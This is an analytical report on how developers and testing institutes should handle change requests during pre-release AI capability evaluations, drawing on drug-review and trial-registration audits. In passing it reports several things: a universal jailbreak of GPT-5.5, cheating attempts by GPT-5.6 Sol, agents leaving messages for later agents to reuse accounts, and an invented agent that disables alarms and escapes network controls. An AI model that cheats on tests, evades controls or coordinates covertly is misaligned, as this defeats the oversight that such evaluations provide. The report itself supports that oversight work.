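The best-known evidence on rushed reviews comes from drug approval. Since the early 1990s, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. By 2008 it promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, and on priority drugs within six. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

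In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied how the FDA's review deadlines affected drug safety. They looked for changes in approval times after the deadlines began, using all "new molecular entities" (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the FDA approved many drugs "right up against the deadline".

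Drugs that the FDA approved just before a review deadline had worse safety records than other drugs. According to the trade magazine MM+M, the agency had approved 97 drugs in the last two months before a deadline since 1993, and 14 percent of them later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 other drugs.

These percentages represent only about 14 and 6 drugs, so a few data errors could matter, and the FDA disputed the data after the study appeared. If four of the 14 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 11 and 5 percent. The general pattern has held up better than the exact numbers. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. This check was only partly independent because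 both studies had the same lead author and examined the same agency.

Another explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review and involve riskier drugs. If so, the deadline might have affected when officials approved those drugs more than whether they did. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his colleagues concluded that the FDA should rely more on staffing and less on deadlines, which they argued would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk.

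Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, which is closer to the scale of a change request. Each promotion cuts the time they are allowed, and those at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, found that as individual examiners were promoted, they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the data covered 1.4 million applications. Examiners at one of the highest pay grades had a 29 percent higher grant rate than those at a much lower one. IPWatchdog also reports Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that doubling the time for each application would reduce the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

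Following the same examiners through promotion removes many differences between individuals, but promotion also brings experience and trust, which could make an examiner more likely to approve applications. The study also has to assume that examiners with enough time usually reach the right answer. Otherwise a higher grant rate after promotion could mean that examiners had previously been refusing too many good applications.

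Frakes and Wasserman explain why rushed patent examiners tend to approve applications rather than reject them. The patent office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time to find a fault has to grant it. Similarly, someone rushed into deciding on a change to an evaluation plan will probably fall back on the default outcome, whether that is approval or rejection.

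Neither study is a basis for predicting how many bad decisions a time limit would cause in an AI test. FDA reviews take months and cover a whole drug, while a change request may concern one line in an answer key. A patent examiner usually hears only from the applicant, but in a joint test the other side has a reason to point out faults in a request, which should offset some of the pressure. The bunching of approvals is more likely to recur. If the only deadline for a request is the due date for the findings, busy people will leave the hardest requests until there is no time to repeat the affected runs. Each request should therefore have its own time limit, starting when the decider receives it.

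### What waiting costs

If a board meets every T working days and a request is equally likely to arrive at any point between meetings, the request waits up to T days, and T/2 on average, before the board discusses it. With a weekly meeting, T is 5 and the average wait is 2.5 working days. That is an eighth of a 20-day window, half the time SecureBio had left after receiving the new configurations, and nearly all of the three days AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

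The testing time lost during a wait depends on how much other work can continue. If a fraction b of the testing has to stop, the average loss is roughly b × T/2. A request to replace the checkpoint may stop all testing, because further runs on the old version could be useless. In that case b is 1 and the average loss is the full 2.5 days. Four such requests in separate weeks would use up ten days, half of a 20-day window.

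If a request affects only one of ten equally long tests, the average loss is at most a quarter of a day, and staff can avoid it by working on the other nine first. Reordering the tests no longer helps near the end of the window. Suppose the window is 20 days, the affected test takes four days to run, and the institute needs the last three days for analysis. The decision then has to come by the end of day 13. To be sure of an answer by then, someone has to submit the request by day 8 if the board meets weekly, or by day 12 if the limit for a decision is one working day.

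The plan should therefore base the time limit on how much testing the request blocks. A few hours is reasonable for a request that stops all testing, while one that affects a single test in the first week can wait a day or two. Having someone on call on Friday evenings would also help, because computers can run tests all weekend. If a question arises at 5 p.m. on Friday and no one answers it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay takes up almost no working time but 64 hours of machine time.

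### If nobody decides in time

Under the plan, a request that is still undecided when the time limit passes can count as approved, count as refused, or go to a named person. Who benefits from delay depends on both this default and the request. In an evaluation of dangerous abilities, the developer usually stands to gain from dropping a test and to lose from adding one, because an extra test may reveal a danger that the others missed.

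| Default outcome | Request to add a test | Request to drop a test |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The institute gains if the developer is slow to answer, because the test goes ahead | The developer gains if the institute is slow to answer, because the test disappears |
| Refused | The developer can prevent the test by not answering | The institute can keep the test by not answering |
| Named person decides | The developer gains only the time she takes | The institute gains only the time she takes |

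As with disputed triggers, the safer default is to keep evidence by approving requests to add a test and refusing requests to drop one. If rushed people do fall back on the default, this one will reduce the harm from their haste.

Both defaults need limits. Either side could submit many additions when the other is busy, hoping that some go unanswered and take effect by default, so the plan should cap the number of open requests and count each added test against the agreed allowance of days. The institute should also score added tests separately, so that very hard ones do not lower the average. If refusal by default leaves the institute with a broken test it wants to drop, it can move that test to the end of the schedule while it waits, without losing any evidence.

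A new checkpoint needs a decision from the named person. Automatic approval could force the institute to start again on a version it knows nothing about, while automatic refusal could leave it testing one that the developer will never release. The independent monitor could make this decision if the parties have given her the power to do so. She also needs a time limit, because otherwise the plan only shifts the delay to her.

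Some scoring disputes need no default, because the institute can publish more than one result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Because it published all three, it did not have to delay the report until the scoring method was settled.

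### When the release date should move

Developers do move launch dates, and a procedure that treats the date as fixed will sometimes force a choice between a bad test and no test. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its cyber abilities before releasing it in stages in September 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company pulled the release of GPT-6.1 later that month. Developers can also reverse a launch. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, suspended access three days later and restored it on July 1.

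A delay is justified when the institute still lacks a valid result that could change the decision to release, but not when the parties disagree about how to present a score or want an extra test that would merely be interesting. AISI's test of GPT-5.5 came close to justifying a delay. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The last completed test had therefore found a serious weakness, and nobody outside the company had verified the repair, which is a good reason to wait a few days.

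Delays hurt developers. One week is between an eighth and a sixth of the usual gap between flagship models, and competitors may release something in the meantime. A staged launch can reduce the harm. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company began with a limited preview of the GPT‑5.6 models at the US government's request and planned to make them generally available in the following weeks. An institute could finish a late test during such a preview. This would suit a test of whether members of the public could misuse the model, since few people would have it yet. It would be less suitable for a test of whether the model itself might act against the organisations using it.

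The plan should also specify whether lost time delays the launch or shortens the testing. Extending the due date after a late checkpoint or a suspension of access helps only if the developer also agrees to hold the launch until the new date. If the institute's harness fails, a cap of perhaps three days on the extension seems fair, because otherwise the institute could delay a launch through its own mistakes. Under any plan, the developer still decides when to launch. If it insists on its original date, the report should list the test as unfinished and give the reason.

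Reporting findings early makes a delay less likely. SecureBio reported the missing refusals after five days, and OpenAI took another week to supply new configurations, which left time to test them before the launch on November 17. If SecureBio had waited until its final report on November 13, a repair that also took a week would have arrived three days after the launch. The drawback of early reporting is that the developer's later requests about the same test are no longer results-blind.

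## Records of reasons: what audits of registered plans found

Readers of the findings can judge a change to the plan only if someone recorded what changed and why. For years, researchers in medicine and psychology have registered dated plans on public sites so that readers can compare them with the published articles. Several teams have made that comparison and found that many articles contained undisclosed departures from the plan.

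### Outcome switching in medical trials

A trial's primary outcome is its main measure of whether the treatment works, and the others are secondary. Researchers who choose outcomes after seeing the data can pick those that make the treatment look better. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines. CONSORT lets researchers change outcomes after a trial starts if they disclose the change and give the reason.

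For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol (a detailed plan) dated before the trial began, and used the public registry entry if there was none. The researcher then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome and for any new ones. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. The team counted disclosed changes as correct reporting and did not judge whether the reasons were good.

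Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87 percent) had discrepancies that needed correcting. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes not labelled as new, an average of more than five per trial.

The 58 trials did not necessarily reach the wrong conclusion, since the average trial had planned 12 secondary outcomes and leaving out one of them may matter little. Omitting a primary outcome is more serious, and 13 trials failed to report at least one that they had planned. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of earlier research, in which eight studies examined whether switching outcomes affected the statistical significance of the published results. Switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

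Other audits suggest the problem extends beyond these five journals. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined many earlier audits, mostly of medical research. It estimated that 29 to 37 percent of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome (based on 6,314 studies) and 50 to 75 percent had one in a secondary outcome. Many of the audits did not record whether researchers had disclosed the discrepancies, so these figures include some that were disclosed. *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations* (Thiele and Hirschfeld, 2023) found discrepancies in 26 percent of studies that had recruited participants in Germany.

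### What happened to the correction letters

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, within the journals' own time limits.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5, all online and two also in print |
| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| JAMA | 13 | 11 | None |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
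| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | None |

Editors at the New England Journal of Medicine replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registered plan. That comparison had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. Both that journal and JAMA said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although they had published unplanned ones.

The editors of Annals objected that registry entries are often outdated and that protocols are a better guide. That may be true, but none of the five Annals trials had a public protocol from before it began. One article said its protocol was available on request, but when the team asked, the drug company Gilead replied that the protocol was confidential. Annals then corrected that statement. It later began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned. The BMJ formally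 corrected one trial, and no other journal formally corrected an outcome in any of the 58 trials.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies of 20 research teams to the 23 published letters. They judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some researchers argued that readers should trust them, or that the discrepancies had not affected the main result. One team said it had settled its outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. This is a reasonable defence, but readers could consider it only if the team reported the change in the article.

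Goldacre and colleagues were judging replies to their own criticism, and JAMA had complained that their letters were repetitive and vague. But the team published all its coding sheets, and researchers and editors had good reason to search them for mistakes. It acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### Undisclosed deviations in psychology

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the first articles to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal Psychological Science. To get the badge, authors had to declare that their plan was permanently available online, but nobody reviewed the plan. They could list any deviations on a form.

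The sample covered 23 articles from 2015 to 2017 and their 38 plans. Claesen and colleagues excluded 11 plans. For four of these, it was unclear which document was the final plan, and the other seven lacked basic details, such as the planned statistical analysis. Two researchers compared each of the remaining 27 studies with its plan on six points: the hypothesis, variables, sample size, rules for excluding data, procedure and analysis.

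Only two of the 27 studies followed their plan on every point, and one more disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed. These deviations were most often in the analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). In an AI test, the equivalents are how the institute scores the runs and which runs it leaves out.

Claesen and colleagues asked the original authors to check these assessments and changed 14 of 162 in response. Some authors had followed a reviewer's suggestion or made a typing error in the plan. Others thought a detail was too trivial to mention, such as routinely removing duplicate internet addresses. Claesen and colleagues do not claim that anyone deliberately hid a deviation. Their sample was small and dated from when preregistration was new in psychology, so later studies may have done better.

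Some authors disclosed changes very well. One team had planned to test 80 children and explained that it had recruited an extra child by mistake. Another excluded four people who had clearly not followed the instructions, said the plan did not cover this exclusion, and reported that including them would not have changed any result. An AI testing institute could write a similar note about runs it excludes.

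Some plans were also hard to check against the article because authors used different terms in each, such as "racial prejudice" in one and "racial bias" in the other. Where a plan was vague, Claesen and colleagues gave the authors the benefit of the doubt, so a vague plan could look better than a precise one.

### Why registration was not enough

In these audits, researchers who registered a plan did not always follow it or disclose their changes. Registration allowed others to find the discrepancies, but usually only after publication, when journals had little reason to act on them.

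There is less evidence about what would work better. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a trial in which researchers sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, with no measurable effect on discrepancies. *Discrepancy review* tested the feasibility of assigning one reviewer to compare the manuscript with the registration. Claesen and colleagues recommend that reviewers check adherence to the registered plan. Giving people a link to the plan is probably not enough, and someone needs to be assigned to compare it with the manuscript before publication.

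In a joint AI test, the developer and the institute can each check that the other followed the plan, but this check doesn't work when both wanted the same change. Someone who did not run the test should therefore compare the plan, the change log and the draft report line by line before the institute issues the report. The independent monitor, if there is one, could do this. If the work took seven hours, the longest time in the medical audit, it would take one person about a day. It would go faster if the plan numbered every test and threshold and the report used the same numbers and terms.

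### How AI evaluators record changes

AI testers have recently begun to get guidance on what to record. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants them to record each change, its reason and its effect on the results, as well as the settings they tried and discarded. Readers who see only the final settings cannot tell how many others were tried. Testers should also record the exact version of the model and the test code, and label each run as debugging, development or final. If they find a bug, they should assess whether to repeat the affected runs and record what they did.

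This July 2026 guidance mainly covers automatically scored tests and leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. It also does not recommend that testers record who approved a change or who objected.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of similar guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31. The draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In July the network still linked to that draft and referred testers to it for more detail on labelling different versions of a test.

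Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, propose a full procedure for registering an AI evaluation. Evaluators set their goals, design the test and write a project plan, then submit these to a time-stamped repository before collecting data. They can deviate from the plan later, but they must document the change at whichever stage it occurs:

- After a pilot test, they may revise the instructions, tools or design, and they record what they learned and how it led to the change.
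- After a first look at the data, they may revise the analysis or exclude some of the data, and they record why.
- While checking the analysis, they may refine their statistical methods, and they record each adjustment and its justification.
- In the final report, they explain every deviation from the registered plan, and they file the report in the repository.

This would have prevented many of the silent changes in the medical and psychology articles. However, evaluators approve their own deviations, including those they make after seeing data. Carro and colleagues say their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines. They illustrate it with five existing studies and one hypothetical one. These examples show how to fill in the forms, but not whether evaluators would disclose more.

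*STREAM* (2025), a reporting standard, covers whether evaluators registered their interpretation of the results in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. *IatroBench* (2026) includes a table of the tests its researchers registered and those they ran. An institute could put a similar table at the front of its report so that readers don't have to search for the differences.

### The fields of a change log

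Existing legal duties to justify changes apply to company frameworks, so the parties need to specify in their evaluation plan what each log entry must contain. The fields below would prevent most of the problems the audits found.

| Field | What to write | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A consecutive number, which refused and withdrawn requests also keep | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry |
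| Times | When the proposer made the request, when the deciders answered, and when the change took effect | Readers can compare these times with the times of the runs |
| Proposer | The person and their organisation | Readers can see which side wanted the change |
| Old and new text | The exact wording of both, with the section of the plan | Nobody has to guess whether two different terms mean the same thing |
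| Reason | The specific fault or event, with the evidence for it | Someone else can check it |
| Results already seen | Which relevant results the proposer and each decider know, but not the scores | Readers can tell whether the decision was results-blind |
| Expected effect | The direction and the largest possible size of the effect on the conclusion | Deciders notice when a small edit could reverse a finding |
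| Decision | The answer, who gave it, and whether the default outcome applied | Readers know whom to ask |
| Dissent | Any objection, in the objector's own words | Agreement does not look stronger than it was |
| Original test | Whether the institute also ran or scored the original version, and if not, why | Readers can compare the two results |
| Actual effect | The results before and after the change | Readers can see how much the change mattered |

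The expected and actual effects need separate fields because the deciders should not learn the scores before deciding. The proposer works out the expected effect from the plan alone, and the institute adds the actual effect after the decision.

Routine events need much less. If the institute restarts a crashed run, one line with the number, time and cause is enough. Most of the text for a longer entry should already be in the change request, so the log need not take much extra time, even in a short test.

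### A sample entry

In this invented example, a model attempts 40 cyber tasks five times each, for a total of 200 runs. Each task is to find a password hidden on a simulated server. The plan treats a success rate of 40 percent or more as dangerous.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Change 7 |
| Times | Requested March 9, 2027, at 10:20 UTC; approved at 15:45; in effect at 16:00 |
| Proposer | A. Osei, test engineer, testing institute |
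| Old text | Section 6, task 14: "The correct password is HARBOR-3391." |
| New text | Section 6, task 14: "The correct password is HARBOR-3319." |
| Reason | The institute rebuilt the server on February 26 with a new password but did not update the answer key. The reference solution now finds HARBOR-3319. The developer's engineer ran it and got the same answer. |
| Results already seen | Osei has read all five runs of task 14 and knows the overall score. Neither decider has seen any results from these 40 tasks or from the developer's own cyber tests. |
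| Expected effect | The correction can add up to five successes, or 2.5 percentage points, and cannot remove any. It can change the conclusion only if the original score is at least 37.5 percent but below 40. |
| Decision | Approved by L. Brandt for the institute and M. Iyer for the developer. The default outcome did not apply. |
| Dissent | Brandt: "The corrected score should come first in the report, because the original key was simply wrong." The plan puts the original score first. |
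| Original test | Yes. The institute scored the same 200 runs with both keys. It did not need new runs, because the harness never tells the model whether its password is right. |
| Actual effect | Added March 10: 61 successes (30.5 percent) with the old key and 64 (32 percent) with the new one. Both are below the threshold. |

Without knowing the score, Brandt and Iyer could see from the correction's expected effect that it was unlikely to decide the result. If the same fault had affected 20 tasks, correcting it could have raised the score by as much as 50 percentage points, and they would have had reason to examine the other answer keys before agreeing.

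### What to keep secret

The developer, the institute and any independent monitor should have the full log. The public can see much of it too, but not the password in the sample entry. The network notes that models may score higher on a test if they trained on its contents, so it recommends keeping questions or answers private. Other entries might describe a way around a model's safeguards or an unrepaired flaw in widely used software.

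Secrecy can also make checking impossible, as when the editors of Annals relied on protocols that outsiders could not read. So the final report should contain a public summary with one line for every numbered request, including those refused. The line for the sample entry could read: "Change 7 corrected one wrong answer key. The institute requested it, and both sides approved it before either decider had seen results. The score rose from 30.5 to 32 percent, and the conclusion did not change." This reveals nothing about how to attack a computer, and it lets readers judge whether the change looks suspicious.

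The log should state when the parties will release any details they left out. They could publish an answer key when the institute retires the task, and a software flaw after its maintainers have fixed it. For details that may stay dangerous indefinitely, such as instructions for making a pathogen, the parties can instead set a date to review the decision to withhold them. They should also name the person responsible for the release, because a general promise to share a document on request may fail, as it did with the Gilead protocol.

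Carro and colleagues allow both private and public registration, and suggest that evaluators could share a private plan with a secure third party or a review board. They leave open who would manage these registrations and how to handle hazardous information. For a joint test, the simplest answer is to give a copy of the full log to an outside body that both sides trust, such as the monitor's organisation. That body should receive each entry on the day of the decision, not at the end of the test.

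### What timestamps and hashes prove

A cryptographic hash lets the parties show later that nobody has altered a secret entry. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different string, and with a sound function it is impractical to find another file that gives the same one. The parties could use it in four steps:

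1. When someone completes an entry, the institute adds a long random number to it and calculates the hash of the whole text.
2. It sends the hash at once to the developer and to an outside timestamping service, or publishes it.
3. The next entry includes the previous entry's hash, which links the entries in order.
4. When the parties release an entry, anyone can calculate its hash again and compare it with the original.

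Without the random number, an outsider who suspected that an entry raised a threshold from 3 could hash each possible new value until one matched. The links make it harder to remove or insert an entry, because every later hash would change. The actual effect of a change comes after the decision, so the institute should add it as a separate linked note and leave the original entry untouched.

A matching hash proves only that the text is the same as the text originally hashed, and a trustworthy timestamp proves that it existed by a certain time. Neither shows that the stated reason was true or that the proposer had not yet seen the results. An engineer could read the scores, then write that she had not, and still get a valid timestamp. Records of who opened the result files would be better evidence, but they would not show whether she had heard the scores from a colleague.

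Hashing also cannot show that the log is complete, because a change that two engineers agree on by phone leaves no record to hash. It does not prevent someone from preparing several versions and later revealing the most convenient one, either. Goldacre and colleagues found a trial with three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, spread across two registries and a protocol. Timestamps would not have settled which set counted. The plan should therefore specify a single official log, and both sides should sign each entry.

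If only the developer and the institute hold the hashes, they can rewrite the log together and calculate new hashes, so at least one copy of the original hashes has to be outside their control. Someone also has to keep the log entries, since nobody can recover a lost entry from its hash.

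## A change process worked through for a four-week model test

The example below is invented, as is every number in it without a named source. A developer asks a testing institute to measure a new model's hacking abilities over 20 working days, from Monday, April 5 to Friday, April 30, 2027, and plans to release the model on May 5. Six change requests arrive during the test. The example puts all six through each of three procedures to give a rough idea of the burden each procedure would impose. A fourth procedure combines the three. Its design is inferred from the evidence on boards, monitors and rules, and no developer or institute has reported trying it.

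### The invented test

| Days | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Setup and small trial runs |
| 3–4 | 40 short hacking problems, five runs each |
| 5–8 | A small office network, 20 attempts |
| 9–11 | A hardened network, ten attempts |
| 12–13 | A search for unknown flaws in real software |
| 14–17 | Reserve |
| 18–20 | Analysis and report |

The plan treats the model as dangerous if it takes over the hardened network in at least three of the ten attempts. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

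- The institute runs one test at a time, in the planned order, because the same few engineers watch every run.
- Attempts at a network run side by side and finish within a day. This is realistic for a fast model. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, that model took a median of 15.4 hours to solve AISI's range Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, so a model like that would need a longer schedule.
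- Money does not limit the number of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve cost $168, so ten more attempts would cost about $1,700.
- Requests arrive at 9 a.m., a working day has eight hours, and everyone answers on time.
- Repeating tests on a new checkpoint takes one day, an extra test takes two, and repairs after a safety stop take one. Together these use up the four days in reserve.
- Each request arrives as if the test were otherwise on schedule, so the delays simply add up.
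- The release date does not move.

A lost day is one the institute spends waiting for a decision or doing runs it already knows are nearly useless. Time spent on work that a change requires does not count as lost.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to check that early results roughly match the developer's reported scores, in case they have received a degraded version of the model. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) also expects developers to give testers past evaluation results where appropriate. Whoever makes the comparison learns how the model did in the developer's own tests, and there is a small risk that this could influence their decisions about changes to the plan. In the example, one engineer makes the comparison during the setup days and takes no part in those decisions.

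### The six requests

- **A scoring bug (Thursday, April 8, day 4).** The plan counts an answer as correct if it contains the right password, but the scoring script rejects answers that end with a blank line. The institute asks to correct the script. The fault affects six of the 40 short problems, so the correction could raise the score by up to 15 percentage points.
- **An easy test (Tuesday, April 13, day 7).** The model took over the small network in all of its first ten attempts. The institute asks to replace the other ten with attempts at a harder network that it has already built.
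- **A new checkpoint (Thursday, April 15, day 9).** The developer has trained the model further and will release the new version instead.
- **A test to drop (Tuesday, April 20, day 12).** The model has taken over the hardened network in four of six attempts, which already crosses the threshold, and the plan obliged the institute to warn the developer. The developer asks to drop the test because one of the network's servers runs an outdated program, which is true.
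- **An extra test (Wednesday, April 21, day 13).** The institute noticed in the logs that the model had switched off some of the network's alarms. It asks for two days to find out whether the model can hide from human defenders.
- **A safety stop (Thursday, April 22, day 14).** An agent gets through a gap in the network controls and posts messages on a public website. The institute ends every run at once and needs a day to close the gap.

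### Three procedures compared

The weekly board meets on Mondays at 9 a.m., and both sides must agree to any change. The on-call monitor decides every request alone, within four working hours if waiting would stop or waste testing and within eight otherwise. The pre-agreed rules allow changes only for scoring faults, easy tests, new checkpoints and restarts after a safety stop. Under all three procedures, the institute can halt its own runs immediately because it controls the machines, so when it does, the procedures differ only in how testing restarts.

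| Request | Procedure | Who decides | Days lost | Left undecided | Chance to slant the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring bug | Board | Both sides, day 6 | 0 | Nothing | Some, if members know the score |
| | Monitor | Monitor, day 4 | 0 | Nothing | Low |
| | Rules | Settled in advance | 0 | Nothing | Low |
| Easy test | Board | Both sides, day 11 | 2 | Nothing | Some: delay helps the developer |
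| | Monitor | Monitor, day 7 | 0.5 | Nothing | Some: the institute proposes the replacement |
| | Rules | Settled in advance | 0 | Whether the replacement suits this model | Low |
| New checkpoint | Board | Both sides, day 11 | 2 | Nothing | High: the developer picks the delivery day |
| | Monitor | Monitor, day 9 | 0.5 | Nothing | Some: the developer describes what it changed |
| | Rules | Settled in advance | 0 | Whether the fixed set of repeats is enough | Some: the developer knows which tests the institute will repeat |
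| Test to drop | Board | Nobody: the sides disagree on day 16 | 0 | Whether the old program matters | High: the sides could trade this test for the extra one |
| | Monitor | Monitor, day 12 | 0 | Nothing | Low |
| | Rules | Refused in advance | 0 | Whether the old program matters | Low |
| Extra test | Board | Both sides, day 16 | 0 | Nothing | High: the same trade |
| | Monitor | Monitor, day 13 | 0 | Nothing | Some: the institute may want a striking finding |
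| | Rules | Refused in advance | 0 | Whether the model can hide | High: a possible danger stays untested |
| Safety stop | Board | Both sides, day 16 | 1 | Nothing | Some: delay helps the developer |
| | Monitor | Monitor, day 15 | 0.5 | Nothing | Low |
| | Rules | Settled in advance | 0 | Which earlier runs still count | Some: the institute chooses which runs to keep |

The board loses five days, a third of the 15 days between setup and analysis. The changes themselves use up the reserve, so the institute would have to drop both the extra test and the software test and still take a day from its analysis. The board would lose three days if it met on Fridays and eight if it met on Wednesdays. If the institute could reorder its tests, it would avoid wasting two days on the easy network. If the board voted in writing within one working day, it would lose three days in total, but it could still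 deadlock over which test to drop.

A regular timetable also helps anyone who wants to cause a delay. A developer that knows the board meets on Mondays could deliver its new version on a Tuesday morning, so that the institute loses four days instead of two.

The board's most serious weakness appears on Monday, April 26, when its agenda includes both the developer's request to drop a test and the institute's request to add one. The members might well approve both, which would look like a fair compromise, but the report would then lose the test that had shown the model to be dangerous. A board should therefore decide each request separately, as American nuclear operators must do with unrelated changes to a plant.

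The monitor settles all six requests and loses a day and a half. Her decision on the new checkpoint is the weakest, because she has four hours to judge a change that only the developer fully understands. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in AISI's tests, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over "The Last Ones" twice as often as the earlier one, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only matched the earlier one. On that range, two versions of one company's model differed more than the older version differed from a competitor's model. Chance may explain part of that gap, but a monitor who accepted the developer's description of an update as "minor" could miss a similar one.

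The rules cause no delay, and the institute finishes with two days to spare because it never runs the extra test. The time saved isn't worth it, because nobody finds out whether the model can hide from defenders. The restart rule is also flawed. According to AISI, during its July 2026 incident one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. In the invented test, a rule that required only that the gap be closed would let the institute count runs in which the model had help from an earlier run.

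### A combined process

Rules work best for changes that both sides can foresee, so the combined process uses rules for those. Disputed or unforeseen changes go to an on-call monitor who has not seen the results and can decide without a meeting. The monitor answers within four working hours if waiting would stop or waste testing, and within eight otherwise. The board meets only between tests, to revise the rules. Either side can stop unsafe testing at once.

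The monitor's answers bind both sides on questions of fact, such as whether an outdated program makes a test invalid. Her answers about access and dates are only advice.

| Class of change | Proposer | Reviewer | Decider | Clock | Default outcome | Log duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring or harness fault | Either side | An engineer who has not seen the scores | One engineer from each side; the monitor if they disagree | 4 hours if testing is blocked, otherwise 8 | The original score stands, with the corrected one beside it | The institute records the fault before rescoring or repeating anything |
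| Test too easy | Institute | The developer's engineer checks the count of successes | Rule: the next test on the agreed list | Same day | The next test runs | The institute records the original score and the replacement |
| New checkpoint | Developer | One engineer from each side reads the list of changes | Rule for the minimum repeats; the monitor for any more | 4 hours | Minimum repeats only; other findings apply to the old version | The developer records what it changed, the institute what it repeated |
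| Dropping a planned test | Either side | An engineer from the other side | The monitor, and only on whether the test is valid | 8 hours | Refused, and the test continues | The proposer declares which results it has seen |
| Reducing access or time | Developer | The institute lists the tests affected | The developer, after the monitor's advice | 8 hours | Access stays as agreed | The developer gives its reason; the institute lists unfinished tests |
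| Extra test | Institute | The developer's engineer checks the access needed | The institute, up to two days in total; beyond that, the developer must consent | 8 hours | Approved within the two days, refused beyond them | The institute records what prompted the test |
| New threshold or scoring rule | Either side | The board | Nobody during the test; the board before the next one | None | The old rule stands; the report may add a second score | The proposer records the request |
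| Stopping unsafe testing | Anyone on either side | Someone other than the monitor reads the runs | Either side alone; to restart, both sides, or the monitor if they disagree | Stop at once; restart decision 4 hours after the repair | Testing stays stopped | Whoever stopped it writes an entry within 24 hours |
| Anything unforeseen | Either side | An engineer from the other side | Monitor | 4 or 8 hours | The plan stands, unless the change only adds evidence | The proposer records it, and the board considers a new rule |

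All hours are working hours, except the 24 hours for recording a stop. Every entry also needs the usual log fields, such as the old and new wording.

Under this process, engineers from both sides correct the scoring script on April 8. On April 13 the institute moves straight to the harder network. On April 15 it starts the minimum repeats while the monitor decides whether to add more. The monitor then refuses to drop the hardened network, because one outdated program does not invalidate the test, and the report mentions the program. The extra test fits within the two-day allowance.

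The test loses time only after the safety stop. If the two sides disagree about restarting, the monitor takes half a day to decide, which would have to come from the time planned for analysis. She also decides which runs still count, but testing can continue while she does.

This comparison favors the combined process because its rules anticipate most of the requests. If the plan had no rule for easy tests or new checkpoints, the monitor would have to decide those requests too, and the loss would rise to a day and a half. The process also has the weaknesses of its parts. For example, the monitor still relies on the developer's account of a new checkpoint.

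The rule for easy tests needs more care than the table suggests, and it will probably be used often. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model also solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once in a suite from Irregular. The institute needs its harder tests ready before the window opens, since they can take months to build. AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy range, and two of the first three models it reported testing there still solved it.

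The order of the list also needs checking. Irregular's suite FrontierCyber has four levels of difficulty:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
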